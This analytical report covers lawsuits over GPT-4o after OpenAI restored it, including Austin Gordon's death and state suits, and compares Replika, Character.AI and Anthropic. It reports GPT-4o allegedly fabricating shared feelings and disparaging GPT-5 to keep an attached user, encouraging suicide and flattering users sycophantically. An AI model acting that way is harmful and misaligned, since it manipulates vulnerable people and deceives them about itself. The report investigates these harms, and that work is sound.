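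People continued to sue after OpenAI retired the model. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in April a woman sued over an ex-boyfriend who had allegedly used GPT-4o to write false psychological reports about her and sent them to her family and clients. In June, a man who had survived a suicide attempt alleged in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) that GPT-4o encouraged him on the day of the attempt. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that there were dozens of private suits by October.

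At least 11 American states have also sued. Florida sued first, on 1 June. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October. Texas followed later that month, as The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reported, and Oregon sued on 17 November. As of December, no court appears to have decided whether GPT-4o caused any of the deaths or injuries.

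Most of the allegations in these suits are not about the restoration. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents brought the best-known case, died in April 2025, four months before OpenAI removed and restored GPT-4o. The restoration can't have contributed to his death, though it could have contributed to Gordon's. The Raine suit can still show what OpenAI should have known by August.

### Austin Gordon's return to GPT-4o

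Gordon was 40 and deeply attached to GPT-4o, according to the suit his family filed in January 2026. During the GPT-5 launch he stopped using ChatGPT for several days, frustrated by its lack of warmth. In the transcripts Dupré describes from after GPT-4o came back, Gordon was relieved and told the model he felt he had "lost something" in the change. GPT-4o replied that it too had "felt the break" and that GPT-5 did not "love" him the way it did.

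The model could not detect that it had been missing from Gordon's account, so this reply was made up and suited his mood. It also gave him a reason not to try GPT-5 again. By October, OpenAI had published a rule against its models increasing emotional closeness on their own initiative, but it had no such explicit rule in August.

Probably no one at OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to disparage GPT-5, the model the company was trying to move people to. A model that learned to give people answers they like could produce such a reply without anyone planning it. The exchange is therefore good evidence of how GPT-4o treated an attached user, but it reveals little about what OpenAI intended.

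Gordon's last long conversation with ChatGPT ended in late October. According to CBS News, his mother, Stephanie Gray, alleges that he had told the chatbot about his sadness and mental health struggles, and that it convinced him that choosing to live was wrong. He was found dead on 2 November, less than three months after the restoration. In her complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, Gray asks the court to order safeguards across OpenAI's products, "especially ChatGPT model 4o".

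Since 3 October, ChatGPT was supposed to send conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Dupré attributes the text about death that Gordon's family found most disturbing to GPT-4o. If that is right, the routing failed when he needed it. If GPT-5 wrote some of the final replies, the restoration had less to do with how the conversation ended, though it may still explain why he was using ChatGPT at all. OpenAI's records should show which model wrote each message.

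The transcripts can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had not restored GPT-4o. Gordon might have stayed away from chatbots, gone back to GPT-5 after a week, or found an older GPT-4o in another company's app. He might also have become unwell for reasons unrelated to software.

Nor can we assume that GPT-5 would have kept him safe. OpenAI reported that it gave over 25 per cent fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If GPT-4o responded poorly in 40 emergencies out of 100, GPT-5 would have done so in just under 30. The difference matters a great deal to the people it protects, but most of those who got a poor response from GPT-4o might have got one from GPT-5 too. (The gap was probably wider by late October, because OpenAI had updated GPT-5 Instant to recognize distress better.)

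Gordon's case confirms one step in the argument about return rates. He left when the warm model disappeared, came back when it reappeared, and said he had felt a loss because it was gone. His return would have appeared as a success on a dashboard of daily users. His case can't show how common this was, or whether anyone at OpenAI was thinking of such users when it restored the model.

### Was GPT-4o designed to hold users?

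The private plaintiffs argue that GPT-4o's agreeableness was a product defect. Jane Doe, who sued in April, begins her allegations in the *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) with "OpenAI designed GPT-4o to never say no." Tech Justice Law's *FINAL A.Brooks AMENDED OpenAI Complaint* (2025) calls GPT-4o the "defective product at issue" and notes that Brooks subscribed to ChatGPT Plus.

Doe's claims include negligence, failure to warn, and strict liability for defective design. Under strict liability, a plaintiff must show that a defective design caused the harm, but not that the company was careless or intended harm. A jury could therefore hold OpenAI liable for GPT-4o without deciding whether it kept the model for the sake of return rates, subscriptions, or customer choice.

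Florida makes the commercial argument in the most detail. It alleges that ChatGPT agrees with people and suggests further topics to prolong conversations, which gives OpenAI more training data and leads users to buy more expensive subscriptions. Subscribers pay a flat fee, but free accounts and cheaper plans have usage limits, so people who talk more are more likely to reach the limit and upgrade. Florida alleges that Brooks upgraded immediately after ChatGPT told him he would need a paid plan to work out his theory.

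This explains less about the restoration, because the people who got GPT-4o back were already paying. It would apply to free users who subscribed to use GPT-4o again, and to Plus subscribers who talked to it so much that they moved to Pro. OpenAI has not published the number of users in either group.

Some of Florida's evidence is weak. The state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but "yes" is the right answer to many questions. The state also cites the link between heavy use and loneliness in the four-week study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, but that link was only a correlation.

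Florida also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", and applies it to the model Raine used. But OpenAI was describing the late April update, which it released after Raine's death. The version he used may well have been sycophantic too.

### What the eight states added

The October suits rely on consumer protection law, which forbids companies from misleading customers. According to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they all allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. Arizona's allegations go further than the other states'. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of concealing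 features that make ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" and of using a design that draws people in to maximize their time on the platform.

If Arizona proved that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximize the time users spend on it, that would show the company's denials to be false. No public evidence proves this, and the internal targets that employees have described are for return rates and daily users.

Idaho gives a different explanation of how OpenAI profited. In the passage quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, the state's attorney general argues that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT was safe, so they relied on it more, which increased engagement and revenue from subscriptions and advertising. On this account, even a blunt, unflattering chatbot could gain users through false assurances, so Idaho could win on this point without proving anything about validation.

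The number of states makes the case look better supported than it is. Florida alleged in June that minors were hooked on a tool that "feigns human compassion to collect their data". Iowa's October filing uses the same wording, and Texas's announcement differs only in using "fakes" instead of "feigns". The states appear to have shared drafts, which is normal in coordinated litigation, but it means several of them are repeating one set of allegations rather than confirming each other's findings. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said no specific incident in his state had prompted the suit, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

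The sums could still be large enough to affect OpenAI's decisions. Oregon alone is seeking at least $2.035 billion in damages, over five times the highest estimate of what GPT-4o's remaining users paid in a year. However, the suit covers ChatGPT as a whole, and the court may award less or nothing.

### The August statement and the restoration

Florida's factual allegations mention neither OpenAI's statement of 4 August 2025 nor the restoration of GPT-4o. The state quotes Altman's claim, made the day OpenAI removed GPT-4o, that GPT-5 was like having a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Its account of GPT-4o focuses on the May 2024 launch, which the state says OpenAI brought forward to beat Google, leaving a week for safety tests. The passages that Common Dreams and FOX 10 Phoenix quote from the October filings don't mention the statement or the restoration either, though the full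 complaints may.

Gordon's family connects the restoration with his death. According to the headline of an earlier Futurism report, which Dupré's article links to, they claim that ChatGPT killed him after OpenAI brought back an "inherently dangerous" model.

The August statement would be hard to challenge as deceptive. Florida law treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to her detriment. OpenAI denied measuring success by time spent but disclosed in the same post that it tracked whether people returned. A state would probably need evidence that OpenAI had an internal target for minutes of use, or that reasonable readers took the post to mean OpenAI didn't pursue engagement at all.

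The restoration is more exposed to a claim of failure to warn. When OpenAI put GPT-4o back in every subscriber's menu, it gave no warning of the weaknesses it had admitted eight days earlier. OpenAI could reply that it had published them on its website, but a subscriber choosing a model from a menu would not necessarily have read the company's blog.

### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI's public replies focus on safeguards. After the eight states sued, it said it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. It also listed parental controls and break reminders, and called for industry-wide rules. It gave a nearly identical reply to Oregon.

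None of this addresses the allegation that OpenAI made ChatGPT too agreeable, and protections for teenagers would not have helped Gordon. After his family sued, OpenAI said it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses "in sensitive moments" with help from mental health clinicians.

Altman told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in exchange for what AI offers and for people's agency, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted the remark as proof of indifference. His reasoning is also the best general argument for restoring GPT-4o, since most adults who wanted it back presumably came to no harm, though the argument is stronger when those adults know the risk they are taking.

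OpenAI's strongest defense against Gordon's family is probably causation. It can argue that nobody knows what he would have done without GPT-4o, and that withdrawing a model from attached users is also risky. The family can answer that he had already stopped using ChatGPT, and that OpenAI restored the model that drew him back.

### Records that could settle the matter

Lawsuits give plaintiffs a right that journalists lack, to demand internal documents. Three kinds would say most about why OpenAI restored GPT-4o:

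- **Results of A/B tests between GPT-4o and GPT-5.** If GPT-4o brought more people back and executives saw this before 12 August, the return-rate explanation would become much more likely. If nobody had run the comparison, it would lose most of its force.
- **Return rates and cancellations by model.** These would show whether people who lost GPT-4o stopped using ChatGPT, stopped paying, or only complained.
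- **Messages and meeting notes from 7 to 12 August 2025.** They could show which of these figures the decision-makers discussed, and whether anyone raised the weaknesses OpenAI had admitted that week.

None of these records appears to have become public by December 2026. Gordon's lawyers have the best reason to ask for the August messages, because their case depends on the model's return. Lawyers for people harmed before the return would find it harder to convince a judge that the messages were relevant.

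A government investigation may address these questions before the lawsuits do. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). The subpoena's demands cover sycophancy, according to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* (theinnovationattorney). *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* (ConsumerAffairs) lists user engagement among the inquiry's subjects. OpenAI says it is cooperating.

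Even if OpenAI hands over the records, the public may not see them soon. Investigators usually keep documents confidential unless they sue, judges often let companies mark internal data as secret, and a settlement could end a case before anyone reads the messages in court.

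## How other chatbot companies handled the same choice

OpenAI's internal records are not public, but other companies' decisions can help show whether it gave in to a pressure that any chatbot maker would feel. The company behind Replika, a companion app, faced a similar protest in 2023 and also reversed its decision. Character.AI withdrew its main product from teenagers in 2025 and did not restore it. Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, retired a popular model in January 2026 but left it available to subscribers.

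### Replika removes erotic role-play

Replika lets people create a chatbot friend or partner. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that roughly half of users had a romantic relationship with their chatbot, and that a subscription cost $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Subscribers could engage in erotic role-play.

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka, the company behind Replika, had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Luka then tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play in every country, and chatbots that had flirted with their users began replying "let's change the subject".

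*What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023), a Reuters story carried by Kitco, describes a man named Butterworth who had "married" his chatbot, Lily Rose, in the app. After three years, the chatbot suddenly began to rebuff him.

Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the reason was that the company didn't yet see how to make unfiltered conversations safe for everyone, according to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*. Users replied that Replika's own advertisements had promised them erotic content. Vice reported that suggestive pictures had been a main selling point in advertisements for yearly subscriptions, and that some subscribers said they had gotten refunds.

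In a Reuters story that Kitco carried on 21 March, Kuyda still said that Replika no longer allowed adult content. Three days later she restored the earlier version for everyone who had signed up before 1 February 2023. In her post, quoted in *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, she wrote that users had told her their Replika's "personality was gone" and that the abrupt change had been "incredibly hurtful".

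Luka took seven weeks to reverse its decision, and OpenAI took five days. Both companies said they reversed course because users missed a particular character and the change had been too sudden. Luka based access to the old version on when people had joined, so newcomers could not get it even if they paid, while OpenAI gave access to paying users whether or not they had used GPT-4o before.

Luka's rule fits its stated reason better, because it gave the old version back to the people who had lost it. If Luka had been trying to raise return rates, it would have had a reason to include newcomers too. But caution about the regulator could explain the rule just as well. Luka also had money at stake, since it depended on subscriptions and erotic role-play had been a subscription feature.

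### What the loss did to Replika's users

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika, written by 3,784 people in January and February 2023, and used language models to sort them by mood.

| | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93.1 | 373.9 |
| Negative posts per day | 22.9 | 140.9 |
| Positive posts per day | 24.0 | 60.1 |
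| Posts that mention mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts that contain the word "refund" | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Negative posts rose sixfold, mostly because people posted four times as much, but their share of all posts also rose, from about 25 to 38 per cent. The researchers found no such rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the season or a general dislike of updates is unlikely to explain it.

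The counts of distress are rougher. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that a model had labelled as sad. They found explicit sadness in 65, and in 40 the users linked it to the loss of the chatbot. Of the 100 posts read that related to serious mental health problems, 34 explicitly mentioned such struggles, and in nearly all of those the users blamed the changes to Replika.

The jump in talk of refunds is the closest thing in the study to a measure of commercial pressure. It doesn't show how many users got refunds, and De Freitas and colleagues had no figures for cancellations. But they note that Replika won most of its customers by word of mouth, so angry posts could lose it new subscribers as well as existing ones. The posts they studied end in February, before the restoration, so they can't show whether it calmed users.

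To test that, they asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had turned cold and rejected them, others that it had not changed. Within each group, some also read that they could go back to the old version. The participants then rated how much they would mourn, on a scale of 100 points:

| | No way back | Old version available |
|---|---|---|
| Companion has not changed | 8.5 | 16.2 |
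| Companion has turned cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The imagined coldness resembles what GPT-4o's users complained about more closely than the loss of erotic role-play does. The option to go back reduced mourning by almost a quarter, which supports the view that OpenAI spared some people distress by restoring the model. But most of the distress remained, and De Freitas and colleagues conclude that companies do better to avoid such changes. The participants were predicting their feelings about an invented update, and their reactions to a real one may differ.

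Their surveys of Replika users suggest why such changes hurt. In one, 101 people recruited from Reddit forums rated their relationship with Replika as closer and more satisfying than their relationship with a close friend, but not than the one with a close family member. In another, 120 users expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite app, car or brand, but less than a pet. People who join forums about a companion app are probably its most devoted users, so these results describe the customers most likely to protest rather than the average customer.

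### OpenAI's earlier dispute over Replika

OpenAI had already argued about such attachment because it supplied a language model to Replika through its API in 2020. Use of the app boomed during the pandemic. Steven Adler, who was then at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika began to charge for erotic messages, users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings. Five years later, OpenAI put GPT-4o behind a similar paywall.

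Gretchen Krueger, the policy researcher who foresaw some of the later harm, asked OpenAI's model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes answered with disturbing, detailed guidance. She and others thought letting Replika use the technology was too risky. Other employees argued that adults should be free to do as they liked, an argument similar to one Altman made in 2025.

OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report which company ended the arrangement or how much it was worth, so the split is weak evidence that OpenAI would give up income to protect attached users. It is better evidence that OpenAI knew how users could react when a company changed the terms of their relationship with a chatbot. That makes it harder to excuse the abrupt removal of GPT-4o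 by saying the reaction was a surprise, although many of the people who ran ChatGPT in 2025 had joined after the dispute.

### Character.AI closes its chats to teenagers

Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities, fictional figures or characters of their own. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who, according to the lawsuit, felt he had fallen in love with one of its chatbots. Other families later sued the company too.

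On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) connect the decision with lawsuits and political pressure. Teenagers could keep chatting until 25 November, with a daily time limit. The company also introduced an age check and, according to Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*, interactive stories in which users choose what happens next but can't chat freely.

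Twenty-seven days is more notice than ChatGPT's users got either time they lost GPT-4o, but some experts still worried that it was too short. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a Berkeley bioethicist warns that teenagers who detached from a companion too quickly might harm themselves.

Some teenagers had used Character.AI for a hobby rather than as a confidant. *How do teens use AI companions?*, published in Business Standard, analysed 2,236 posts by users aged 13 to 17 on the company's Discord forum before the ban. Many described "comfort bots", but 59 per cent of the users had built their own characters, and one had written a three-book saga through them. As with GPT-4o, emotional and creative uses were hard to separate, and the company withdrew both.

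Character.AI does not appear to have later restored the chats for teenagers. Users' wishes had less influence here than in the other cases because the affected users were minors, whom parents, legislators and regulators wanted to protect. Restoring the chats would therefore have added to the company's legal troubles, whereas OpenAI could present its reversal as respect for adults' choices.

### What happened to its use and income

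Public figures are too inconsistent to show how many users Character.AI lost because of the restriction. De Freitas and colleagues put its active users at 28 million in 2024. In October 2026 the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* reported more than 20 million monthly users, but Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reported roughly 12 million. The fall could therefore be under 30 per cent or over 50 per cent, and the sources may define an active user differently. The company was also adding advertisements and usage limits, which probably drove some adults away.

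Nearly a year after the restriction, the remaining active users spent an average of two hours a day talking to the chatbots, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*.

Character.AI's total monthly revenue still reached its highest point, $5.3 million, in August 2026, according to Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*. The company had launched advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, so it may have lost subscriptions because of the restriction but more than replaced that income from these new sources. Subscriptions brought in at most $2.8 million a month and at times less than $1 million, according to 404 Media's figures in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

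The company's problem was its costs. It spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025 and about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026 ($56.1 million in total). Salaries and benefits added about $2.5 million a month. Even in its best month, revenue fell about $4 million short of those two costs, not counting legal fees. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

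Character.AI named legal and regulatory pressure among the causes of its failure. But Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company said its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. Its failure is therefore poor evidence that a company can't afford to take an engaging chatbot away from vulnerable users, and better evidence that long conversations are expensive. With 12 million users, its $5.3 million a month came to 44 cents per user, while computing cost about 58 cents.

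In December, Character.AI chose a buyer for its app and business at $24.7 million in cash, subject to a judge's approval, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The price is about $2 for each of its 12 million users. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

### Anthropic on engagement and retired models

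Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has criticized engagement measures more broadly than OpenAI, which has rejected only time spent. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* promises to keep advertising out of Claude, partly because advertising would reward the company for increasing how much time people spend and how often they return. Anthropic writes that these measures "aren't necessarily aligned with being genuinely helpful".

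Anthropic didn't promise to stop measuring either one. It earns money from subscriptions too, and a subscriber who stops opening Claude will probably cancel, so the company has an incentive to bring people back even without advertisements. It also reserved the right to change its policy, provided that it explains why.

The position suits Anthropic commercially. The company describes itself as focused on businesses and developers, and in August 2025 it depended less on individual subscribers than OpenAI did. An engineering firm that buys Claude to write software has little reason to pay for a chatbot that makes its staff feel understood. Anthropic also advertised its policy. After OpenAI announced that it would test advertising, Anthropic ran a campaign around the Super Bowl with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude," which Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads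 In ChatGPT* describes. This doesn't make Anthropic's argument wrong, but the company gave up less by adopting the position than OpenAI would have.

On 4 November 2025, three months after the protests over GPT-4o, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview each model before retiring it. It had also published a page to help users move to another model. Its reasons for the promises included the loss to users who value a particular model and the possibility, which it called speculative, that models have interests of their own.

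Anthropic did not promise continued access to old models, explaining that the cost of offering them grows roughly in proportion to their number. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised the commitments as going beyond anything he had seen from other laboratories, but wanted some practical form of continued access. Still, preserving the weights is the minimum that the coalition campaigning for GPT-4o asked of OpenAI in July 2026.

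Anthropic then went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to all paying users of its chatbot, and to developers on request. It made no similar promise for other models. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* praises the model's honesty and "emotional sensitivity" and calls it "beloved by many users". A copy on another site dates the announcement to 25 February 2026, twelve days after OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

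Anthropic's decision to keep Opus 3 available looks much like OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o, since both gave paying users access to an older model with an appealing character. Anthropic also announced no safeguard for users who might grow too attached to the model. But there is no record of Opus 3 having problems like those OpenAI admitted in GPT-4o, and Anthropic considered Opus 3 its best-aligned model when it launched in 2024, so keeping it available was a smaller concession.

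### The cases side by side

| | Replika, 2023 | GPT-4o, August 2025 | Character.AI, 2025 | Claude Opus 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company withdrew | Erotic role-play | ChatGPT's default model | Open-ended chat for under-18s | An older model |
| Who objected | Users, many with romantic attachments | Users, for emotional and practical reasons | Some experts, who feared abrupt loss | No protest comparable to GPT-4o's on record |
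| Who paid | Subscribers | Subscribers, about 5% of weekly users | Subscribers and advertisers | Subscribers and businesses |
| What it restored or kept | Old version, for accounts from before 1 February 2023 | The model, for paying users | Nothing; guided stories instead | The model, for paying users and, on request, developers |
| Safeguards | Age checks, introduced with the removal | None at first; routing of sensitive messages from September | Age checks and, before the ban, a daily time limit | None announced |

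Replika is the best evidence that OpenAI was not alone in reversing this kind of change. Its maker, Luka, was a much smaller company with a different product and no broken router to fix, but it also gave attached customers the old version back. Both companies relied on individual subscribers, and both had removed, without warning, something people used for intimacy or comfort. Both also still had the old version, so restoring it was quick and probably cheap.

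Character.AI's decision suggests that legal and public pressure can outweigh the wish to keep users, at least when the users are children. It doesn't show what the company would have done about adults, whom it continued to serve for two hours a day. Anthropic also chose to keep a well-liked model, but its decision is harder to explain by consumer pressure alone because it had less to fear from individual subscribers. Its staff's affection for the model, which Anthropic mentions, may have mattered as much as income.

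Four cases can't establish a rule, though. They differ in the users' ages, the legal risk, the notice given, the cost of keeping the old version and the company's dependence on subscribers. Any of these differences could explain why Luka and OpenAI reversed their decisions and Character.AI did not. The decisions may also have influenced one another, since Anthropic wrote its commitments after watching the protests over GPT-4o.

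The cases are also known because they made news or because a company publicized them. Suppose that chatbot companies withdraw 100 models or features in a year, users protest loudly against ten of the withdrawals, and the companies reverse four of those ten. If journalists write about the four reversals and one refusal, companies will seem to give in to 80 per cent of protests, when they gave in to 40 per cent and reversed only 4 per cent of all withdrawals. A fairer test would use a complete list of withdrawals, including the ones nobody noticed, and compare how much subscription income each company had at risk.
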